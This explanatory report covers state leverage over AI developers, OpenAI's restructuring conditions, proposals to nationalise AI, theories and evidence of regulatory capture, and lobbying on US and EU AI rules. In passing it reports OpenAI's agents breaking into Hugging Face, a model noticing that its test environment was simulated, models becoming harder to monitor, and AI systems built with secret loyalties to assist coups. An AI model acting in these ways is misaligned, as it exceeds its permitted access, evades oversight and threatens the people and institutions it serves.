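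If the government instead demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards, the demand would be harder to defend as an order for an existing product. Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* argues that safety training affects how a model reasons, so a retrained Claude would be a different and less predictable system. Joel Dodge, an industrial policy lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told AP that no government had used the Act to make a company build a product it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service.

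Hegseth chose the supply chain designation instead, so no court had to decide. The threat may still have had some effect, since a company can't safely ignore a law with criminal penalties just because its meaning is uncertain.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of Delaware and California won lasting commitments from OpenAI in 2025 without spending money or invoking national security. OpenAI wanted to change its structure to make it easier to raise capital. Both attorneys general supervise OpenAI because it is a Delaware nonprofit with charitable assets in California, and they could have fought the change in court. OpenAI badly needed them not to object, and nobody else could give it that assurance.

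OpenAI's December 2024 restructuring plan would have left the nonprofit as a separate charity with no stated role in AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigns on the issue. Under the version that the attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted in October 2025, the nonprofit controls a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the conditions.

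| Condition | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them | The nonprofit's board |
| On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | The nonprofit's board, by replacing directors who ignore the rule |
| A safety committee can halt a release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee |
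| OpenAI gives 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a new mission, a change of control, weaker nonprofit rights or a move out of California | California's attorney general, who can hire experts at OpenAI's expense |
| The company reports publicly on its mission every year and meets state officials regularly | The public and California's attorney general |

California's attorney general can enforce the state's memorandum with OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end it alone. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, who are "all of humanity". Members of the public are not parties to the California agreement, so they rely on the two attorneys general to act.

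Neither document gives an attorney general the power to stop a release. That power belongs to the nonprofit's safety committee. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is not on the company's board but may attend all board meetings. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since testified in court that the committee twice formally asked for models to be delayed and met no resistance. His testimony is evidence that the power is real, though he did not explain what was wrong with the models.

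Not For Private Gain (2026) doubts that the committee can supervise OpenAI properly. Its members work part-time, and the coalition found no public sign that the nonprofit has staff to help them. Under the agreements, OpenAI also has until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and it had not named one by September. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warning signs before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The coalition considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, and much of its case rests on what OpenAI has not disclosed. The annual report that OpenAI must publish would be an obvious place to respond.

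The conditions protect OpenAI's purpose from its investors more than they give the state control over the company. OpenAI still decides whether to release a model, but the final decision on safety now belongs to people who are not allowed to consider profit. The two states got information, advance warning and a way to go to court.

OpenAI lost some autonomy, because it can't leave the California agreement without the state's consent. It also agreed to keep its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' legal duties, and the memorandum mentions the jobs and tax revenue the company brings. Neither the headquarters commitment nor these economic benefits have an obvious connection with AI safety. OpenAI may have been happy to stay, but when a company needs an official's consent, the official can ask for things that have little to do with why the consent is required.

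### Gradual control, a single project or nationalisation

Together, these powers could amount to state control without a formal takeover. Kalash argues that nationalisation usually starts with equity stakes, dependence on procurement, export controls and the allocation of computing power, rather than with a seizure. By that definition, he thinks the nationalisation of AI has already begun. But the definition is very broad, because a government can subsidise an industry and restrict some of its exports without running it. American developers still decide what to build.

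In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be leading a project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The project might work through contracts and joint ventures with existing companies. He argued that start-ups could not protect such a system from Chinese spies, and that a technology with that much military power belonged under a democratic chain of command.

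In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) favours public ownership for a different reason. He does not want a few very rich men to control a technology he compares to a weapon of mass destruction.

The US government would need authority from Congress to formally nationalise an AI developer. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes. At its March 2026 valuation, OpenAI alone would cost $852 billion, almost 100 times the government's $8.9 billion investment in Intel.

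Opponents worry about how much power a single owner would have. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the proposals as part of a long history of calls for political control of new communications technology. Forethought, a research non-profit, examined a narrower question in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

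Forethought tentatively concluded that merging the Western AI projects into one would be worse than keeping them separate. A merger would pool their chips and researchers and end the race between them, but it could alarm China into speeding up. A government might guard one project better than companies guard several, though a single project would be a more tempting target for spies. Forethought found the effect on the concentration of power much clearer, because the merged project would have no Western competitor to limit what it could do.

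Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, also at Forethought, explained in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how this could end in a seizure of power. People who take over a state have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some refuse. AI systems that can do the same work might remove this obstacle if their builders made them loyal to one leader, openly or secretly. A small group could also gain an advantage from exclusive access to the most capable models for planning or cyberattacks. A single national project makes such access more likely. The paper recommends audits for hidden loyalties, rules against helping with coups, and giving several branches of government access to powerful systems.

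Supporters of a national project can reply that private ownership carries the same danger. The head of a company could also build a model with a secret loyalty, and he faces no election and less scrutiny from Congress than a president does. Davidson and colleagues also include company leaders among the people who might attempt a coup, so their argument supports dividing control of advanced AI more than leaving it to private companies.

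The case for one project assumes that courts, Congress and elections could still restrain a president who controlled the most powerful AI, and that foreign rivals are close enough to justify the risk. The case for several developers assumes that they are independent enough to check the government and each other. What happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 casts doubt on that independence. Having several companies does little to protect against a concentration of power if the same few officials can decide when each may sell.

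## When does industry influence on policy become capture?

Industry influence on policy becomes regulatory capture when it leads to a result that harms the public. A developer can therefore lobby a government, advise it or lend it staff without capturing it. A bad government decision about AI is also not evidence of capture by itself, since developers may have had no part in it. Developers have good reason to seek influence over officials who can take their products off the market. Researchers have documented many attempts to influence American AI policy, but they know much less about what those attempts achieved.

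### The two-part definition

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, an agency that writes a bad rule no company wanted has made a mistake but has not been captured. It is also not capture when companies persuade an agency to adopt a rule that benefits the public, even if they also profit.

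Expertise offered to a regulator is a form of influence, and it can help or harm the public. Suppose an agency plans to publish a fixed list of dangerous questions and approve any model that refuses to answer them. An engineer from a developer points out that companies could train their models on the list, so the agency keeps its questions secret, and the public is safer because of the developer's influence. If the same engineer persuaded the agency to accept the developer's own summary instead of a test, the agency would again be relying on outside knowledge, but the public would be worse off, and that would be capture. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation desirable because agencies need outside knowledge, especially in AI, where companies know much more than officials do.

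Defining the public interest is harder. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but the experts also mentioned innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty, which can conflict with it. Someone who mainly fears cyberattacks and someone who mainly wants new medicines quickly could disagree about whether a lenient rule harms the public.

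### Why companies organise and the public does not

The best-known theory of capture, published by the economist George Stigler in 1971, claims that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). Established companies might, for example, support a strict licensing rule because it keeps new competitors out.

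The economists Laffont and Tirole explain in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988) that Stigler built on the economist Mancur Olson's work on collective action. Members of a small group each have more at stake, so they are more willing to pay for lobbying. Suppose a rule lets five developers charge 100 million customers an extra $2 a year. Each developer gains $40 million a year on average, enough to pay for a large team of lobbyists, while customers have little reason to travel to a hearing to save $2.

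The theory allows for industry to lose. After consumer groups became powerful in the 1970s, another economist, Sam Peltzman, described officials as choosing among competing interests and sometimes deciding against business.

### What it costs to keep an agency quiet

Laffont and Tirole examined how an agency can help a company by withholding what it knows. In their model, the company knows whether its technology is cheap to run. The agency sometimes finds out, with proof, and sometimes finds nothing. Congress depends on the agency's report, so it cannot tell an agency that found nothing from one that is hiding something. If the agency hides proof that costs are low, Congress pays the company more than it needs to.

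Suppose the agency's silence is worth 100 to the company. The company can reward the agency, but each unit of benefit that the agency receives costs the company 1 + λ. The extra cost, λ, exists because bribes can lead to prosecution and because officials value favours such as entertainment at less than the favours cost. The company will not spend more than it gains, so the most the agency can receive for its silence is:

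100 ÷ (1 + λ)

If λ is 1, the company spends 2 for every unit the agency receives. The company will spend at most 100, so the agency can receive at most 50, and Congress must offer it at least 50 to disclose the truth. If secret favours cost the company nothing extra, λ is 0 and the reward must be at least 100. If strict rules raise λ to 4, a reward of 20 is enough.

#### Testers' pay

Suppose a bad test result would delay a launch and cost a developer $100 million. With λ at 1, the tester's reward for disclosing the result would have to be $50 million, five times CAISI's annual budget. No government will pay that, so governments have to make it harder for the developer to buy the tester's silence, or make that silence less valuable to the developer.

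Strict rules on gifts and jobs make it more expensive for a developer to buy a tester's silence. So does a second tester with the same evidence, because the developer then has to pay both from the same 100. With λ at 1, the two testers can receive 50 in total, or 25 each. Joint testing by the American and British institutes offers this kind of protection.

Laffont and Tirole conclude that the best organisational response to capture is to reduce what interest groups have at stake in regulation. CAISI cannot block a release, so a developer has less to gain from its silence than from the silence of a tester that could. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous model, which would better protect the public against a bad release but give developers more to gain from influencing the evaluators.

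Paying testers for alarming results would be a mistake. In the model, the agency can hide evidence but cannot invent it, whereas real test results often need interpretation. For example, GPT-6 Astra sometimes noticed that the internet around it was simulated, and UK AISI had to judge what that meant. A tester who earned a bonus for alarming results would have a reason to dismiss such doubts. It is safer to pay testers a good salary that doesn't depend on their findings.

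#### Testers' careers

Laffont and Tirole write that cash bribes are uncommon but that officials' hopes of a later job in the industry are pervasive. They quote J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defence, on military officers who manage contracts. An officer who is too strict with a contractor may hurt his chances of a second career after he retires, so he has a reason to be lenient even if nobody has offered him anything.

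Jobs are also a cheap reward for a developer to give, because it gets a skilled employee for the money when it hires a former tester. The extra cost λ may therefore be close to zero or even negative. Banning testers from working for developers after they leave government would remove the temptation, but it would also put off many of the people a testing institute needs. Wei and colleagues recommend stronger ethics rules, balanced against the government's need for technical experts, and mention better public salaries as another way to keep staff.

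### Too much information, or too much respect

A company can also influence an agency by giving it more information than it can handle, which the law professor Wendy Wagner calls information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes her argument that well-resourced participants gain an advantage from the volume of technical material they submit. An agency with three engineers that receives a thousand pages of objections may drop a requirement because it has no time to check which are sound.

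Officials may also favour an industry because they trust its people, who may seem similar to them, belong to the same social circles or have high status. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture. As ProMarket summarises his argument, regulators have the same mental shortcomings as everyone else, so neither personal gain nor their stated policy views fully explain their decisions. In AI, a minister might accept a famous chief executive's opinion of a risk over that of an unknown academic with better evidence.

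Cultural capture is difficult to prove because it can happen without an official receiving anything. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, acknowledged that the hard part is distinguishing it from ordinary ideology. An official who opposes strict AI rules may have absorbed that view from friends in the industry, or may have held it before she met them.

### Staff who move between government and industry

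Officials who join a developer take their knowledge and contacts with them. Wei and colleagues report that two of their experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who became involved with the AI company Mistral and lobbied to exempt it from European rules. Another expert noted that the top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. The timing is suggestive, but it does not show that the aide obtained the extra seat or that the seat changed any policy.

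People who move from industry into government can bring the industry's assumptions with them, along with knowledge the government badly needs. UK AISI recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and has still published results that embarrassed OpenAI, so where testers used to work is a poor guide to what they will do.

Companies can also pay for government posts directly. One expert told Wei and colleagues that some government posts have no public funding and need outside money. A congressional staffer with technical training, even one paid by industry, may stop a badly written bill. But a former staffer said that more technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme regulation less likely, which can help or harm the public, depending on the regulation.

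The experts disagreed about how much such moves mattered in early 2024, and two did not see them as a major problem. Others expected them to become more common once governments had rules to enforce, because the people who wrote the rules would be valuable to companies trying to comply with them or get around them. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts worked outside the industry.

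### What experts saw in early 2024

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They promised every interviewee anonymity and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

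| Route of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Managing information, such as withholding facts about a model | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Information overload | 1 |

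Agenda-setting includes telling officials that regulation would mean losing the race with China, or directing attention to chatbots and away from surveillance. One expert thought that companies' public promises, such as the White House commitments of 2023, also in effect set the agenda for regulation, since lawmakers may start from what companies already do and never consider anything stricter. Wei and colleagues add that such self-regulation can still be beneficial.

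Wagner's theory had little support, since only one expert mentioned overload. The experts gave more support to the status part of Kwak's theory, but none thought regulators had come to identify with the AI industry the way he believed they had with finance.

Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence it had. The interviews cannot settle the matter because the sample was small and not random, and it excluded developers' employees, who would know most about their companies' aims. There was also little policy to capture at the time. Researchers repeating the study today could ask about the testing framework of August 2026 and the people who helped to write it.

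### What 100 news articles can show

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, sorted corporate influence into 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, private meetings, retaliation against whistleblowers and exaggerating what AI can do. They then found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum and 3% of the Reuters stories. Because that gap is so wide, the total of 249 depends heavily on which articles the team read.

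Two people labelled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped the labels they could not agree on. The final labels are more reliable than the first ones, but the initial disagreement shows that mechanisms of capture are hard to recognise even with written definitions.

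Some of the 27 mechanisms that Birhane and colleagues list would not meet Wei and colleagues' definition. One that came up often is disregarding existing laws. A company that breaks copyright law may do serious harm, but it hasn't changed policy unless it also persuades officials to tolerate the violation.

The articles also described ten high-profile cases of people moving between government and industry: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of them, officials owned part of a company while in office. Owning part of a company is a more direct conflict of interest than hoping for a job there later, because the official gains as soon as the company does.

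Birhane and colleagues write that they did not try to measure how far capture occurs, and that their results cannot link any mechanism to a regulatory outcome. Yet they call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their catalogue of mechanisms is useful for identifying possible capture, but calling it an emergency would require evidence about outcomes that they did not collect.

### Who brings evidence to regulators

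When an American agency proposes a rule, it normally has to invite and consider public comments before deciding. If Wagner is right about information capture, companies should be filling their comments with technical material. Tran and colleagues tested this using comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from 10 federal agencies. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against comments they had labelled by hand.

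In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations. Universities cited 2.4 times as many, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Only individuals cited fewer than businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own organisation's work, which about half of business comments did. The team had also expected businesses to promote their own work more than others did, as an earlier study had found in the food industry. Of all such citations, 55% came from 38 commenters, 5% of the total, including 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and nine universities. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for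 universities, though Tran and colleagues present that comparison as exploratory.

These results are evidence against information capture through public comments alone. But counting citations misses some of what a company can tell a regulator. An engineer who describes how her employer's unreleased model behaves has nothing to cite. The agency may find her description more useful than 20 articles, but it can't check whether the description is accurate.

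The study leaves out most comments from the public. Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 of the 13,698 comments because they were shorter than two pages, and individuals had written about 80% of those. After further exclusions, 2,664 remained. They also could not measure whether the evidence affected the outcome, because many of the proposals had not led to a regulation. They cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups and then rejected their arguments.

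Besides filing public comments, companies can try to influence an agency through private meetings, testimony to Congress and the press. Because comments are public, a company may save its most persuasive arguments, or those it would least want the public to see, for private meetings.

### Do safety rules protect the largest developers?

Many critics of AI regulation fear the outcome Stigler described, in which large companies welcome strict rules because small ones cannot afford them. A requirement that costs every developer $10 million a year would take half the revenue of a company that brings in $20 million, but only about 0.07% of Anthropic's, based on its run rate of $14 billion in February 2026.

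One expert, a former congressional staffer, told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up.

But most of the experts worried about having rules that were too weak, or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that it applied to AI. One argued that developers had little to protect because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. That is no longer true. The other considered regulatory barriers irrelevant when training a single model can cost a billion dollars. This argument still has some force, since a $10 million requirement would add only 1% to that cost. It is weaker for small companies that adapt existing models cheaply, if the rules also cover them.

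The same company might support a modest national law that matches its current practice and oppose a stricter one that would delay its next model. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A speech in favour of regulation is therefore weak evidence of a company's motives, and the amendments it proposes are more informative. For example, lawmakers can exempt small developers by applying a rule only above a certain amount of computing power, but companies have tried to raise such thresholds so that fewer models count as advanced.

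The evidence suggests that companies more often seek weak rules, though it comes largely from people outside the companies and from a time before the US government tested models under a White House framework. Each rule still has to be judged separately. A safety requirement that happens to suit large developers is not capture if the public needs it and a cheaper version would not work.

### Who uses the charge of capture?

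Politicians with very different views of business complain about capture. Senators Mike Lee, a conservative Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a progressive Democrat, both took part in a 2016 forum on the subject, according to the Tobin Project's *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. A conservative may conclude that the state should regulate less, while a progressive may conclude that it should regulate more independently.

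Companies also make accusations of capture. Wei and colleagues question whether some self-serving accusations are sincere, including statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. An investor in AI start-ups benefits if lawmakers see safety rules as a trick by large developers. Wei and colleagues also cite research on Boston, where the charge that taxi companies had captured their regulator helped to justify deregulating for-hire passenger transport. That charge could have been both true and useful to the taxi companies' new competitors.

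The case against a central regulator does not depend on the motives of those who make it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that frontier developers could gain great influence over a government AI regulator without corruption. It adds that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry, who could press the same regulator to restrict AI for their own benefit. A regulator that is tough on developers may therefore also be serving a private interest.

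This is a good reason to be careful about how much power one agency gets, but it doesn't show that the public is better off without an agency. If industry persuades lawmakers not to regulate a serious danger, that can also be capture. Private regulators can be captured too. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which proposes licensing private bodies to do much of the regulating, warns that they might collude with the AI companies that pay them.

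Someone who distrusts a developer's support for a rule should equally distrust an investor's opposition to it. Either argument may be sound even though the speaker profits from it, so lawmakers have to judge the rule by what it would do.

### Evidence that would show capture in a given case

Tran and colleagues, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, write that a policy matching a company's wishes is not enough to show capture. Officials may have reached the same conclusion for their own reasons. To show capture under the definition used by Wei and colleagues, an investigator has to establish a harmful outcome, industry influence, and a connection between them.

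| What to establish | Useful evidence | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The policy harms the public | A goal set out beforehand in a law or order, and results that fall short of it | The policy gave up one public benefit to gain another |
| Industry tried to influence it | Records of meetings, payments, job offers and requested changes | The company was supplying facts that the agency had asked for |
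| The influence changed the policy | Drafts from before and after the request, testimony from officials, or similar decisions without industry pressure | Ideology, security concerns, or a lack of staff and money |

CAISI has been silent since June 2026, which plausibly harms the public because its reports helped people judge AI models. White House officials reportedly told it to go silent, and none of the reporting describes a developer asking for this. OpenAI reportedly told the administration that CAISI should keep its power. The evidence so far therefore suggests political control of a tester, which is a loss of independence but not regulatory capture.

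David Sacks's background in venture capital is not enough on its own to tell whether his warning about overzealous testing reflects cultural capture or ordinary ideology. The administration openly wants an AI industry free of burdensome regulation, so ideology would explain the warning equally well.

This assessment would change if an email surfaced in which a developer asked officials to stop a particular report. It would also change if CAISI turned out to have softened a draft finding after a company complained, even though the original test result was sound. Congress could demand such emails and drafts.

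## What have developers asked of lawmakers, and what did they get?

Since 2023, lawmakers in California and New York and officials in Brussels have softened AI rules in ways that developers wanted. Developers have had less success with Congress, which has passed neither the override of state AI laws that much of the industry wants nor the mandatory national rules that OpenAI called for in September 2026.

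As with capture, developers getting what they asked for does not prove that they influenced lawmakers, so successive drafts and lawmakers' accounts are also important evidence.

| Measure | What developers asked for | What happened | Who else wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Anthropic asked for amendments. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill | The legislature made many of Anthropic's changes, then the governor vetoed the bill | Some Democrats in Congress, investors and academics opposed it |
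| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Google and Microsoft wanted optional checks for discrimination and looser copyright duties | The third draft did both. The final text tightened copyright again | The US government wanted a lighter code |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI wanted federal or EU commitments to count as compliance | It became law, with limited recognition of federal rules | The governor's expert group had recommended more transparency |
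| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Industry groups opposed the original bill | It became law with lower fines and weaker duties | The governor wanted it closer to California's law |
| Colorado's AI Act (2024) | xAI sued to block it | The state replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026 | The US Justice Department also sued |
| Federal override of state laws | OpenAI and trade associations wanted a single national standard | Congress had not passed one by early December 2026 | The White House and Republican leaders in the House |

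### California and New York

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down. In July 2024 Anthropic asked the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. The legislature made both changes in August. Wiener said publicly that he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals, so the company almost certainly influenced the text. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

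OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI safety. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his company xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, as OpenAI wanted, but for a different reason. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, and he rejected the view that California had no role. Companies may have influenced him privately, but his veto message is not evidence that they did.

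A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal body such as CAISI. The law only lets state officials accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's. An earlier version also required independent audits starting in 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement.

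New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to remove the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. In February 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $14 billion a year, or $1 million in less than 40 minutes.

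Industry groups had lobbied against the original RAISE Act, but Hochul also had her own reason to want New York's rules to resemble California's. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the outcome and asked for a federal law to follow. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Who wrote Europe's code?

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet those duties, and companies that sign it can more easily show that they comply. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, organised the drafting. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that 13 independent experts wrote the code between September 2024 and July 2025, with input from more than 1,000 participants.

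Developers had better access than most other participants. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the Commission invited them to separate workshops with the drafting chairs because developers were the code's "main addressees". *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found 15 American companies on the reported guest list, nearly half the total. About 350 other organisations could attend only the general meetings, where they had to submit questions in advance through an app and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

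Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants in the process heavily outnumbered the developers. This was true of the general meetings but not of the workshops.

#### What changed between the drafts

The second draft required developers to check their models for "large-scale, illegal discrimination". Corporate Europe Observatory obtained confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for this check to become optional. The third draft, published in March 2025, made it optional. It also replaced a duty to check the copyright status of other companies' datasets with a duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

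The two companies probably coordinated, since their wording was identical, and the draft then changed the way they wanted. But according to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General-Purpose AI Code*, the drafters gave their own reason for the change, which was that a model's developer cannot foresee every use, so the companies that build products on the model should be responsible for violations of fundamental rights.

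Others besides the developers also pushed for a lighter code. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the code. The Commission had also promised to cut regulation to make European companies more competitive. Either the US objection or this promise could have led to a weaker draft without any lobbying paper from Google.

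The final text went partly in the other direction. Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* found that its copyright requirements were significantly stricter than those in the third draft. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes additions to the report that developers of the riskiest models must send the AI Office, including five random samples of inputs and outputs from each model evaluation. Officials can use these samples to check a developer's interpretation of an evaluation against some of what the model produced. Discrimination did not return to the list of risks that all these developers must assess.

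Several members of the European Parliament complained about late changes to the code that weakened risk assessment and removed some public transparency. They also asked why most developers had reportedly received the full final draft when Parliament had not been consulted on those changes. CCIA's European branch complained that the code was still too prescriptive and that some of its copyright provisions had become worse. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the code. This evidence fits that conclusion better than the claim that companies dictated the code.

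Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that campaigners were taking a complaint to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest among the consultants who helped run the process. The lead consultancy, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award while it was supporting the AI Office. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants arranged meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. The consultants could have left inconvenient objections out of their summaries, but none of the insiders described a case of this.

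#### Signatures as leverage

In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), Nemitz (a former director at the Commission) and Oueslati argue that officials gave companies leverage by treating corporate signatures as the measure of the code's success. A developer could threaten not to sign, which would give the drafters a reason to offer it concessions.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, objecting that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and xAI must still obey the Act and show in other ways that they meet the duties in any chapter they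 did not sign.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €14 billion could therefore be fined up to €420 million, far more than any single fine under the American state laws.

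The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security and independent evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

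By November the Commission had gone back to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how many safety incidents they had had, whether any had affected the EU, and how they had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) summarises an open letter whose signatories warn that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on how much computing power a developer used.

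The Commission has much more control over developers than the code's voluntary status suggests. Developers could bargain over the text, but they now have to answer to the Commission, which can fine them. How much the Commission knows still depends on its technical staff.

### The campaign to override state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI proposed exempting developers from state AI rules if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Anthropic wanted a national transparency standard, but Amodei opposed a plan in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that plan from a budget bill. A second attempt to attach an override of state AI rules to unrelated legislation also failed, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

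The White House then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. In May 2026, National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found that much of the order remained unfinished, including the Commerce Department's review of which state laws to target.

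In March 2026 the White House published a plan for legislation. It would stop states from regulating AI development or penalising developers when someone else uses their products illegally, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). States would keep general laws against fraud and laws to protect children. Both restrictions on states would clearly benefit developers, but the administration also opposes regulation on principle, so it is impossible to tell from the plan alone how much lobbying mattered.

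This campaign came closest to success in Colorado. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement before any court ruled. But Polis had expressed reservations about the old law when he signed it, long before the lawsuits. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

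#### A bargain in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the largest developers would have faced regular independent audits and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that CAISI would also have received $100 million a year for three years, ten times its current annual budget.

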